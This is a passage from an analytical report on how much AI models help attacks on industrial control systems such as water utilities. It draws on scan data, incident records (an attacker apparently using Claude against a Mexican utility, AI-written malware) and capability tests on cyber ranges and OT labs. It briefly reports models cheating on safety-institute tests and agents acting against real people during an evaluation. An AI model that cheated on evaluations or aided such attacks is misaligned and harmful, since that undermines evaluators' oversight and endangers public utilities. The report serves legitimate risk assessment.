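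Scanners miss newer equipment as well, especially when a service runs on an unusual port. Durumeric and colleagues compared Censys with a random sample of the internet and estimated that it finds 98% of services on the ten most common ports but 62% across all ports. Those percentages are for all types of service, mostly web servers, so coverage of control systems could be better or worse. Censys also excludes networks whose owners request it, but those make up only 0.03% of the address space.

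Location errors don't affect the national total, but they distort counts for smaller areas such as states and cities. An IP address on a mobile network usually maps to the place where the carrier's traffic joins the internet, which can be hundreds of miles from the device. Cheek found Verizon's hosts concentrated in four towns that house such junctions, so a map of exposed controllers by state largely shows where carriers have their equipment. This also casts some doubt on Forescout's finding that 22 exposed hosts were in cities attacked in July, since 19 of them were on one mobile carrier. The map coordinates that some of them shared may be better evidence of location than their addresses.

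This limitation affects the second factor in the harm formula, the share of reachable installations that someone attacks. Converting Minnesota's 30 or more attacked water systems into a share requires the number of exposed water systems in the state, which no scan can supply.

### Watching traffic instead of scanning

Every count so far came from scanners that contacted devices. Two research groups instead watched the traffic that control systems were already sending, mainly at internet exchange points, where separate networks pass traffic to one another. This independent method can detect a control system that doesn't respond to scanners but does exchange traffic with its operator.

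Nawrocki, Schmidt and Wählisch (2020), in *Uncovering Vulnerable Industrial Control Systems from the Internet Core*, examined traffic samples from a large European internet exchange and from a link between Japan and the United States, from October 2017 to April 2018. Industrial messages were hard to find because they made up only about one in a million of the packets sampled at the exchange. Selecting packets by port alone gave 40 times as many as a standard analysis program recognised as industrial, and only 14% of those the program recognised passed further checks. Scanners also send industrial messages, so the researchers removed traffic from known scanning projects and from addresses that had also contacted honeypots. In the remaining traffic, they found unprotected control systems that the scanning projects had not detected.

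Barbieri, Conti and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods directly in *Assessing the Use of Insecure ICS Protocols via IXP Network Traffic Analysis*. They sampled one packet in 4,096 at an internet exchange in north-east Italy for 31 days in January and February 2020 and identified 168 addresses exchanging genuine industrial traffic. Shodan listed fewer than 2% of these addresses. Only 7% of the control systems that Shodan listed on the networks connected to the exchange exchanged any industrial traffic.

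Sampling so thinly sounds as though it would miss most systems, but it need not. The researchers assumed that a working control system sends at least one packet a minute. Over 31 days that is 44,640 packets, so the chance of catching none of them is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{4096}\right)^{44{,}640} \approx 0.00002.$$

The assumption matters a great deal, however, because a tank gauge that reports once an hour sends only 744 packets in the same period, and the sample would miss it about 83% of the time. The sample would also miss any system whose traffic stayed within one carrier's network or took another route. Many remote water sites may fit one of these descriptions, which could explain why some of the systems on Shodan's list showed no traffic in the sample. Nearly half of that list also used a general messaging protocol that is common in consumer gadgets, which is another part of the explanation.

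Most of the 168 probably sat behind filters that accept connections only from known addresses. A stranger cannot reach those systems, so they are not exposed, and the tiny overlap does not mean that scans miss 98% of exposed systems. The filtered systems carry a different risk. About three quarters of the industrial hosts that Barbieri and colleagues observed used no encryption or protection against tampering, so someone positioned along the route could read or change the messages. Few attackers can get into that position, whereas anyone can contact an exposed lift station. Both studies are old and cover only a few routes, so scaling their results up to a world total would be guesswork. They are most useful as evidence that a control system can depend on the internet without appearing in any scan.

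### What no scan shows

Even with all of these errors fixed, a list of the exposed Rockwell installations in the United States would not show which ones were protected. Flare could identify models, and 998 of its 1,512 hosts, or about 650 installations after Cheek's correction, belonged to the two controller families that the FBI and EPA named. But a controller in a targeted family may not be open to attack. Scanners stop at the login, so they cannot tell a strong password from a factory default.

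Software versions are of limited use in interpreting the counts. Of Forescout's 22 hosts in the affected cities, 19 ran a version with a known flaw, but an attacker could use that flaw only if a particular function was switched on. Forescout could not confirm that it was, and the effects the cities described did not require any software flaw. Censys said it did not identify any host in its July count as a victim.

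A scan reveals even less about what the controller does. The same model, with the same reply on the same carrier, could run a park's irrigation or a town's only well. Censys has noted that industrial protocols rarely carry this context. The damage from an attack also depends on how many hours of water the tower holds, whether a second well can take over, and whether anyone on the night shift knows how to start the pump by hand. These facts are even harder to learn from a scan.

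## Incident reports and government advisories: attacks with and without AI

Incident reports supply some of the facts that a scan cannot. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes an attack that stopped the pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, and also hit other towns. A water operator found the pump stopped on a Monday morning in late July 2026. The crew took the plant offline, and the city asked its about 1,700 residents to save water while a storage tank kept the taps running. Within a couple of hours, workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow.

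Nobody has reported that attackers used AI in Braham or in the other attacks described here that disrupted a physical process. Together, these attacks are the closest available thing to a baseline. A smaller set of cases, all from the year to August 2026, involves reported or inferred AI use. Comparisons between the two sets are limited because attackers in the first set may have used AI without anyone reporting it.

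### Attacks before the July wave

The main precedent is a campaign that began in November 2023. The CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, compromised at least 75 devices made by Unitronics. At a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the attackers made the devices display anti-Israel messages. The figure of 75 comes from *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and four other US government bodies. It is one of the few figures in the record that counts devices attackers got into rather than devices they targeted.

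The agencies published that advisory on 7 April 2026 because of a new campaign. Since at least March, a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting exposed Rockwell controllers at local governments, water utilities and energy companies. The attackers tampered with the controllers' programs and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some victims lost money or had their operations disrupted. The agencies learned this by working with the victims, so the basic facts are probably sound. They did not say how many victims there were or, as Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of Iran-Linked Cyber Hacks on Water, Energy Systems* (2026) pointed out the same day, where the attacks took place.

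The advisory also lists internet addresses that the FBI saw the group use. The earliest is from January 2025, 14 months before the first disruption the agencies describe. The group may have spent those months preparing, or it may have caused disruptions that nobody traced to an attack.

On 22 July, FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury (2026) reissued the advisory under the same title with more serious findings. The attackers had also targeted controllers from Schneider Electric and Siemens. At one US victim, a controller kept doing its normal job but no longer kept the process within safe limits. The agencies also found that changes to controllers had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without the operators knowing. Code that the CyberAv3ngers put on controllers in the 2023 campaign was still turning up more than two and a half years later.

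Removing a safety limit while leaving everything else running takes some understanding of the industrial process, and AI seemed most likely to help with that understanding. A state-backed group did this in 2026, and the agencies mention no AI, so the ability belongs in the baseline for state-backed attackers. AI would add more if it gave the same ability to attackers without state backing.

### The wave of late July 2026

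Attacks on Minnesota's water systems began four days after the update. Accounts agree that there were about 30 targets but differ widely on what happened to them. American University writes that hackers "tried to break into" at least 30 municipal systems on 26 and 27 July. McLaughlin, citing state officials, writes that an attack "targeted" the operating technology at more than 30. Stanciuc (2026), in *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*, writes that the attackers knocked out controllers at more than 30. Stanciuc's account implies that nearly every attempt succeeded, but American University's doesn't show how many did. Forescout reports confirmed effects on operations in only four cities, so "targeted" is the safest word.

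The confirmed effects were mostly loss of view, where operators can no longer see levels, pressures and alarms, and loss of control, where they can no longer start or stop equipment from the screen. The FBI and EPA reported on 30 July that attackers had locked operators out of their controllers. Every victim they describe lost view, and some also lost the function of the equipment itself. At least one organisation found that someone had altered the programs on its controllers at several sites.

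The attacks had physical effects in some towns. Utilities reported pressure loss and flooding to the FBI. A pump station in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, failed overnight, and officials briefly told residents to boil their water. Maple Plain, Minnesota, declared a short state of emergency. McLaughlin also mentions outages in New Jersey and Michigan. In a bulletin to the sector, CISA (2026) confirmed boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". It said the attackers were targeting utilities of all sizes and urged even those with mature security to check their external connections.

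Manual operation did most to limit the harm. American University describes utilities shutting down the control computers and sending staff out to run pumps and valves by hand. In Braham, stored water gave the crew enough time to do this. A utility with an empty tank, or with 16 sites and two employees, would have had more difficulty. Manual operation also requires someone to stay at the pump until the controller works again, and counts of disrupted systems don't include that labor.

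The attackers seem to have chosen easy targets, since McLaughlin reports that they attacked devices on the open internet with no additional protection. But Rob Lee, who heads the industrial security firm Dragos, told her that he could not recall "this many targets at once with operational impact". Lee also knew of victims outside the water sector, and no official count includes them.

#### How many systems

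The FBI and EPA gave the first national count of states with cyberattacks on water systems, which was at least seven. By early August the count had risen to at least 12, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*, which relied on people familiar with the matter. The attackers may have moved on to new states, but some of the rise probably came from utilities that read the warnings and rechecked faults they had blamed on bad modems.

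In late August, CISA said it had observed "malicious cyber activity targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector in July. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes the statement and notes that federal agencies had not previously published a count of the attacks. The figure covers the whole month, so it may include targets of the earlier Iranian campaign as well as those of the wave that began on 26 July.

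It is also unclear what CISA counted as a "system". SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) describes the systems as utilities, while TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* describes them as controllers. If CISA counted sites or devices, seven cities like Plymouth, which had 16 affected sites, would be enough to pass 100. Comparing the 75 devices of 2023 with the 100 systems of July 2026 also gives little evidence about whether attacks are growing, because the first figure counts devices compromised over a whole campaign and the second counts targets of an unclear kind in one month.

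According to SecureWorld, CISA said that none of these attacks had caused significant disruption. This fits poorly with CISA's own bulletin four weeks earlier about boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. CISA may have meant that no community lost its water for long, which would be consistent with everything reported from Minnesota. SecureWorld goes further, describing the attacks as largely attempts at reconnaissance and access, which can't be right for the utilities that lost pressure or had flooding.

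#### How firm is the link to Iran?

The US government has formally attributed the spring campaign to a group affiliated with Iran. It had not done the same for the late July wave when McLaughlin wrote on 12 August, and TechRadar still called the attribution uncertain on 27 August. DiMolfetta (2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*) obtained a memo sent to the water industry that mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence about Minnesota.

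People outside the government have been more willing to blame Iran. Slowik, a researcher who tracks foreign hackers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command was behind the wave. An unnamed expert told McLaughlin that intelligence pointed the same way and that the attacks were opportunistic but "almost certainly a result of the war". *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that Iran is the likely culprit because its hackers have a long record of targeting water systems, including an attempt in April 2020 to raise chlorine levels in Israel's water.

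The argument from habits is reasonable, but the July attacks only partly match the spring campaign. The FBI and EPA name different Rockwell models from those in the April advisory, and most of the July victims were locked out, while the spring attackers altered programs and screens. The best link between the two is the organisation that found altered programs at several sites. Another attacker could also have copied the idea, because the agencies had been publishing warnings about exposed controllers since April.

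The sources disagree on whether anyone has claimed the attacks. CSIS states that the CyberAv3ngers did, while McLaughlin reports that neither the group nor the Iranian government had. A claim might have appeared after McLaughlin's article, but it would add little evidence, because CSIS notes that Iranian groups publicise their attacks for effect and sometimes exaggerate or invent the results.

Suspicion of Iran spread to other incidents. When hackers breached Micro-Comm, a supplier to the water sector, the FBI told the company that the attack was opportunistic rather than targeted, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*. Iran still most likely carried out the late July wave. But an uplift baseline depends on what kind of attacker was responsible, because a military cyber unit needs much less help from an AI model than a teenager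 does. If someone less skilled was behind the wave, unskilled attackers could already compromise the easiest exposed controllers.

### The Mexican water utility

The best-documented attack with AI took place in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into 11 government organisations and the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material. They asked Dragos to help with the water utility, and Dragos examined more than 350 items, most of them attack programs written by AI. Dragos published its account, *AI in the Breach*, in May.

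The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and revise the software, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data and write up results in Spanish. After getting into the utility's office network in January, the attacker asked Claude to survey it but did not mention industrial equipment. Claude identified a server that connects the office network to the control systems as a valuable target and looked for a way through. Its attempts to get past the login failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

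According to Dragos, AI let the attacker produce tools in hours that would traditionally have taken days or weeks. It also supplied knowledge the attacker lacked. The attacker showed no real understanding of industrial systems and had no prior plan to attack any, but Claude recognised the utility's industrial systems and came up with the idea of attacking them. On the landing page for the full study, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos concludes that because far more attackers work on office networks than know control systems, AI could steer the larger group towards industrial targets.

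The evidence that AI supplied knowledge is better than the evidence that it saved time. Dragos could see what the attacker asked for and what Claude did, so it had direct evidence that the focus on industrial systems came from the model. Dragos estimated that the same work takes "days or weeks" without AI, but nobody timed a comparable attacker. Dragos has the experience to make such an estimate, but it also sells monitoring for industrial networks, and its main advice to readers is to improve their monitoring.

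Dragos overstates the case when it writes that AI helped the attacker develop a "viable access pathway" to the control systems, since the only pathway it describes ended at a login the attacker did not get past. Elsewhere it is more restrained, saying that the techniques were all publicly known, that current models offer no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and that it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure on its own in real attacks. Dragos made this assessment in May, about an attacker who used models from the previous winter. Both developers have released more capable models since then, so the failed login is poor evidence of what an attacker could do with AI at the end of 2026.

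### Malware for desalination plants

AI can also help people produce malware that doesn't work. In April 2026 the security company Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, malware meant to disrupt Israeli desalination plants, and press reports treated it as a serious threat. Dragos' report *ZionSiphon* called it a poor attempt to make industrial malware with a language model. The code was full of errors, and many of the details it relied on did not exist in any real plant. Dragos concluded that it could not have caused significant harm or dangerously changed chlorine levels.

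The case shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI was used. Dragos inferred it from the code, which contained invented but plausible details, a typical mistake of language models. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* agreed that the software did not work but listed AI assistance only as a possibility, along with an intent to frighten people. A human author who knew little about desalination might also have invented such details. Nobody can be sure without the author's records, which were available in the Mexican case.

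Dragos estimates that a working version of ZionSiphon would need months of research into the industrial process and the particular victim, and probably an earlier intrusion to collect the information. The spring attackers had already done something close to this at one US victim, where they changed a safety limit without stopping the controller. If Dragos is right, ZionSiphon's author used AI to skip the part of the job that AI of that time could not do well. An author who knew the field would have noticed the problem, which is a reason to expect AI to help experts and beginners differently.

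### The advisory on Siemens controllers

The broadest claim about AI came from the US government. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA on 19 August 2026, says that unnamed attackers are using AI and public information about known weaknesses to write programs that attack exposed Siemens controllers in the United States. The main targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make working tools of this kind and also helps attackers adapt when defenders respond.

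The advisory is less clear about what the attackers have done with these tools. Parts of it describe them getting into controllers and reading or changing the data on them. The agencies judge that this was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and NSA (2026) used similar words in its press release. The agencies list only potential consequences, from damaged equipment to injured workers. They don't say how many controllers were compromised, and they report no disruption at any site.

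"Dramatically" is a claim about uplift, since it compares attackers who have AI with attackers who don't. But the agencies give no measurements for either group. They don't say how long such a tool used to take to build, how long it takes now, or how skilled the people behind these tools are. The claim is still plausible, because current models write most kinds of software well, the necessary information is public, and five agencies with access to secret intelligence agreed on the wording. However, they wrote the advisory to make owners act quickly, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether AI saves an attacker half the time or nine tenths of it.

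Several of the agencies referred reporters' questions to the White House and the NSA. Neither had responded, nor had Siemens, when *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) was published. Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that tests industrial systems for weaknesses, told Greig he thinks that the barrier for attackers used to be expertise and is now only time, and that disruption will take little effort once the reconnaissance is complete. ZionSiphon is a reason to doubt that disruption will be so easy. A program that can change a value in a controller is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what the value controls, although an attacker who only wants to stop a pump needs to know much less.

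The advisory fits Dragos's findings. Both accounts describe attackers who relied on public knowledge and known weaknesses, and a model can make existing techniques take less effort without inventing new ones. Dragos's account is easier to check because it describes what the company examined and where the attacker failed. The agencies give only their conclusions and do not say how they know that AI wrote the programs.

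The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. Its entry on the advisory, *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026), describes hackers using AI-written programs to compromise systems in energy, water and manufacturing. The entry carries a note that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Still, a researcher who used the monitor to count AI attacks on infrastructure would add one to the total based on an advisory that names no victim.

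### Whether AI changed the outcome

| Case | AI use | Control equipment reached | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 campaign | None reported | At least 75 devices | Defaced screens, replaced programs |
| Spring 2026 campaign | None reported | Yes, number not given | Disruption, financial loss, disabled alarms and shutdowns |
| Late July 2026 wave | None reported | Yes, number not given | Lost view and control, pressure loss, flooding, boil-water notices |
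| Mexican water utility | Shown by the attacker's own material | No | Compromised office network |
| ZionSiphon | Inferred from the code | No known use | None |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Stated by US agencies | Apparently, number not given | None reported |

All the known physical effects come from attacks with no reported AI use. But the attacks with and without reported AI use differ in almost every other way, so we can't conclude that AI makes attackers less effective, or that it makes no difference. The spring attackers, and probably those of 2023 and July, had government backing. They also directly attacked exposed controllers, many of which had little or no protection. The attacker in Mexico came in through an office network, didn't set out to attack a water system, and was stopped by a working login. A skilled person without AI might well have failed at the same point.

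In Mexico, AI probably changed what the attacker attempted but not the outcome for the control systems. Without AI, an attacker who knew nothing about industrial equipment would most likely have taken the office data and ignored the server. In the harm formula, the share of installations attacked rose while the chance of success stayed low. If the utility had left that server unprotected, the extra attempt could have caused an extra disruption. The effect of AI therefore depended on how well the target was protected, and most utilities don't know how many of their own servers are poorly protected.

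The control systems behind that server may not have been exposed to the internet, so a scan could have missed them. Attacking them resembles what Murray and colleagues call "target uplift", though at first the attacker mainly lacked the idea of attacking them.

If the agencies are right, AI may have let more people take part in the Siemens activity and work faster, but the outcome so far looks like the early stage of an ordinary campaign. The Iranian group also seems to have had a long early stage, from January 2025 to the disruptions of March 2026. The lack of reported damage by 19 August is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the tools work. Controlled tests are better suited to that question because they can hold the target constant and vary only the AI.

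The July wave suggests that AI could add little speed or skill to attacks on the easiest targets. Attackers targeted more than 30 systems in one state within about two days, and nobody has reported that they needed AI to do it. They were already fast, and more skill would have helped them little against controllers with no protection. AI could still increase the number of people who try such attacks. It could help attackers more when controllers have a working login or the goal is lasting damage, because fewer people have the skill those attacks require.

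A developer assessing a new model at the end of 2026 should include all six cases in the baseline. For a baseline without AI, the 2023 campaign deserves the most weight because it came before attackers widely used AI tools. But it may not have been entirely free of AI. In its coverage of the April advisory, SecurityWeek noted that OpenAI had publicly reported in October 2024 that members of the CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT.

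### Gaps and biases in the record

The CyberAv3ngers' use of ChatGPT became known because OpenAI could see its users' conversations. The victims could not have discovered it. A controller's log may record a connection and a changed setting, but the entry is the same whether the attacker wrote the program alone, copied it or asked a model for it. Using AI to read a manual or choose a target leaves no trace at the utility. In Mexico, investigators knew about the AI only because they obtained the attacker's material. If an attacker runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a private computer, no provider can see how it is used.

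Attackers therefore almost certainly used AI in some of the attacks with no reported AI use. Siemens controllers were already among the Iranian group's targets in the July update, and the August Siemens advisory names no attacker. If the same people were behind both, the spring campaign belongs at least partly with the attacks that used AI, and some of the harm now counted as baseline may have involved AI.

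Security companies and commentators may also overstate AI's role, since AI attracts attention and they have reasons to mention it. One executive whom SecureWorld interviewed about the July attacks said that AI helps adversaries find exposed equipment and work faster. That is reasonable as a general remark, but it was not a finding about those attacks, and the same executive added that "the vulnerabilities were already there". ZionSiphon got headlines before anyone had established that it could do anything. The AI group could be too small because of hidden AI use or too large because of loose claims, and with only three cases in it, correcting one could change the comparison.

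Under-reporting affects both groups. Operators in Braham discovered the attack because a pump stopped. A small utility may have no way to notice an attacker who copies a controller's program and leaves without disrupting anything. State officials told McLaughlin that much work remains before anyone can monitor local systems and hunt for intruders there, and that the water sector lacks the money and expertise to do it alone. WaterISAC, which distributes warnings in the sector, has about 400 members, while the country has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems. Utilities can also report to the FBI or their state, so the reporting rate may be much higher than the membership rate, but many small ones will first hear of a campaign from the news.

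Failed attempts and quiet intrusions are the easiest to miss, so public reports overstate how often attacks succeed and understate how patient attackers are. If AI's main effect so far has been to speed up reconnaissance, as the agencies say of the Siemens activity, most of that effect is on the activity that public reports cover least. Reports also depend on publicity. After the warnings of 30 July, a utility with a dead controller had a reason to suspect an attack that it would not have had in May.

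The advisories are poor data. None of the three joint advisories in 2026 gives a number of victims for that year. The single federal figure for July has no defined unit and doesn't show how many of the attacks succeeded. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) therefore charts the attacks by combining press reports with the judgement of CSIS analysts. The charts can reflect where local officials spoke to reporters, so a state with no entries may have had either no attacks or no press coverage.

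The agencies may have good reasons to withhold details. Naming victims would discourage others from coming forward, and explaining how the agencies recognised an AI-written program might reveal an intelligence source or teach attackers to hide better. But the agencies could, with little of that risk, publish the number of controllers that attackers entered, the number of sites that lost view or control, and whether the evidence for AI came from a developer's records, the attacker's own files or the style of the code. The public record is consistent with attackers having entered either 12 controllers or 1,200, which would call for very different responses.

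## Controlled tests: AI models against industrial equipment and simulations

In a controlled test, the tester chooses the target and the AI model, and can count failures as well as successes. Most published tests are capability tests, which measure what a model can do, usually on its own. Uplift studies compare people with and without the model. Testers have run capability tests on real and simulated control systems, but the closest uplift trial, by the research organisation RAND, used tasks from general computer security.

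### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has two cyber ranges, isolated simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. The Last Ones is a corporate network with about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps. In both, the model starts with access to the network and works without human guidance. AISI sells no security products, but SpecterOps sells them, including ranges for organisations that test AI. Its page *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking it for designing and building both of AISI's ranges.

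AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Newer models got further. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the corporate scenario, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which lets models work for longer, increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. A larger budget requires more money but no technical skill from the person running the model.

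The gain was log-linear: each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. It added about six for Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens. If the same rate held beyond the budgets that AISI tried, Opus 4.6 would need tens of billions of tokens to complete all 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed them within 100 million. An attacker can therefore make some progress by using more tokens, but at this rate a newer model would need far fewer tokens to make the same progress.

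Counting steps makes progress look faster than it was, because the later steps take longer. The best single run among the seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives an estimate of 20 hours for the same network. These estimates are rough, so comparisons between a model and an expert on this range are uncertain too.

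None of the seven models got past the third of Cooling Tower's seven steps in any run. The most recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably, and they averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps. In April, Mythos Preview took over the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts but did not finish Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to finish the corporate attack, did not finish Cooling Tower either, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

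A model first finished Cooling Tower in May. AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts there and 6 of 10 on the corporate network. Anthropic had not released a new model between the two versions, so AISI warned that a later version of the same model can noticeably change an assessment.

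With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The improvement on the corporate network, from three successes to six, could be luck, because two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large in more than a third of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is firmer in one respect, because a single success is enough to show that the model can carry out the attack.

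### Failures before the controllers

Cooling Tower models a plant whose controllers sit behind ordinary IT. AISI found that both the first version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got stuck on the IT steps, and it cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean Mythos Preview was bad at attacking OT. The reason is clear if we split the chance of finishing into two parts:

$$P(\text{finish}) = P(\text{reach the controllers}) \times P(\text{finish} \mid \text{controllers reached}).$$

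When the first factor is close to zero, the product is too, whatever the second factor is. A model that never reaches the controllers gets the same score whether it knows a great deal about industrial equipment or nothing at all, so the score gives no information about how it would handle the controllers.

The success in May puts a lower bound on the second factor. A product of two probabilities can't be larger than either of them, so if the newer version finishes 30% of the time, it must succeed at least 30% of the time once it reaches the controllers. It could also succeed every time it reaches them, with all its failures happening on the IT steps. AISI could tell these cases apart by starting some runs with the model already at the controllers.

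Only the second factor applies at a lift station with an exposed PLC, because an attacker doesn't have to get through an office network first. Both would apply at the water utility in Monterrey, where an attacker using Claude got into the office network and then failed at a login. The low scores before May were therefore not good evidence that models couldn't help someone attack exposed equipment. For the same reason, the later success is stronger evidence that AI extends attacks to better protected plants than that it makes lift stations less safe.

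### Scores for newer models

Several stronger models have appeared since May, but AISI has not announced a Cooling Tower score for any of them on its blog. One reason may be that it paused its riskiest cyber tests after reporting in August that AI agents had taken action against real people during an evaluation. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

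Results from other tests suggest that newer models would do better on the part of Cooling Tower that stopped their predecessors. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares two OpenAI models on individual tasks from simulated network attacks. The newer GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100%, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They were almost equal at evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's next Mythos model, came out in June and improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

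Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm and government contractor, tests whether AI models can carry out a complete attack on a corporate network. It ranked 18 models in September, and only Claude Mythos completed the attack (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). In a later edition of the firm's *Cyber Weapon Index*, Claude Opus 5 took full control of the test network in every attempt, and three models had reached what the firm calls autonomous frontier capability. Neither edition tested attacks on control systems.

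Constantin reports that a cheap harness, software that helps a model carry out a task, closed the gap between the models, so their ranking was less stable than it looked. A model may score badly only because it lacks the right harness. Since attackers can use harnesses too, testing a model without one may understate what they could do with it.

Scores can also overstate a model's capability if it breaks the rules of the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found that five models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

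### A hardened office network

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and little defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI said in April that networks like these would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models. On 1 December it published results for a harder range, described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). SpecterOps helped to build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design.

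The range, called Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. Despite the name, the company is not a power company, and the range has no control systems. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that protects individual computers. AISI did not deliberately build an attack route into it. The model had network access but no login to the company's systems, and its goal was to gain administrative control of the research section.

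GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to AISI, both Astra models devised new techniques for the problems they met, which it had not seen models do on any earlier range.

Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra could not defeat fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict AISI's result. Irregular and AISI probably meant different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had strong protections, but AISI had switched off one group of Windows defences that did not work well in the simulation, and Zero Energy's systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and nobody was monitoring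 the network or responding to the intrusion. The two results are compatible if GPT-6 Astra can defeat a well-built network with some gaps but not one without gaps. Irregular may also have given the model less time or computing power.

For control systems, the result bears mainly on the first factor, the chance of getting through the office network. A plant with networks like Zero Energy's might have relied on them to keep attackers away from its controllers, and two models can now defeat at least one such network unaided. The result does not show what the models would do next. AISI also did not test how much the models could help a human attacker, so even for office networks it did not measure uplift directly.

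### Tests on industrial equipment

Booz Allen has gone further than AISI by letting models act on physical machinery. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported on 14 October that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated OT laboratory. In one case, they started from a compromised device at the edge of the network and reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They navigated industrial systems they had not seen before, changed approach when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes.

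These are the best results so far against real industrial equipment, and they suggest a large advance since May, when the strongest model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. But meeting every objective is a weaker achievement than succeeding in every attempt. Suppose a model succeeds only 30% of the time and gets ten tries at each of eight scenarios. The chance that it meets all eight objectives at least once is

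$$\left(1-0.7^{10}\right)^{8} \approx 0.80.$$

Given enough tries, a model no more reliable than Mythos Preview was on Cooling Tower could therefore produce a perfect record. The 16-minute figure is easier to interpret because it is a measured time, but it depends on how the laboratory's network was built and how much the model knew at the start. It also excludes the time needed to compromise the edge device.

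Causing lasting damage is also harder than making equipment move, because it usually requires knowing what the particular process can tolerate. A laboratory with eight scenarios can sample only a few such processes.

Booz Allen has several commercial interests in the subject. It sells security services for industrial systems and runs an OT laboratory in Virginia, according to its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that when Booz Allen published its September ranking, it also presented a new AI security product and defensive "playbooks" that it said cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95%. It therefore benefits if customers believe both that AI attackers are dangerous and that Booz Allen can stop them. It has also been a partner of OpenAI since June, according to Lyons-Burt's *Booz Allen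 Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* (2026). This gives it a stake in the reputation of one developer whose models such tests compare. These interests don't make the October results wrong, but they are a reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

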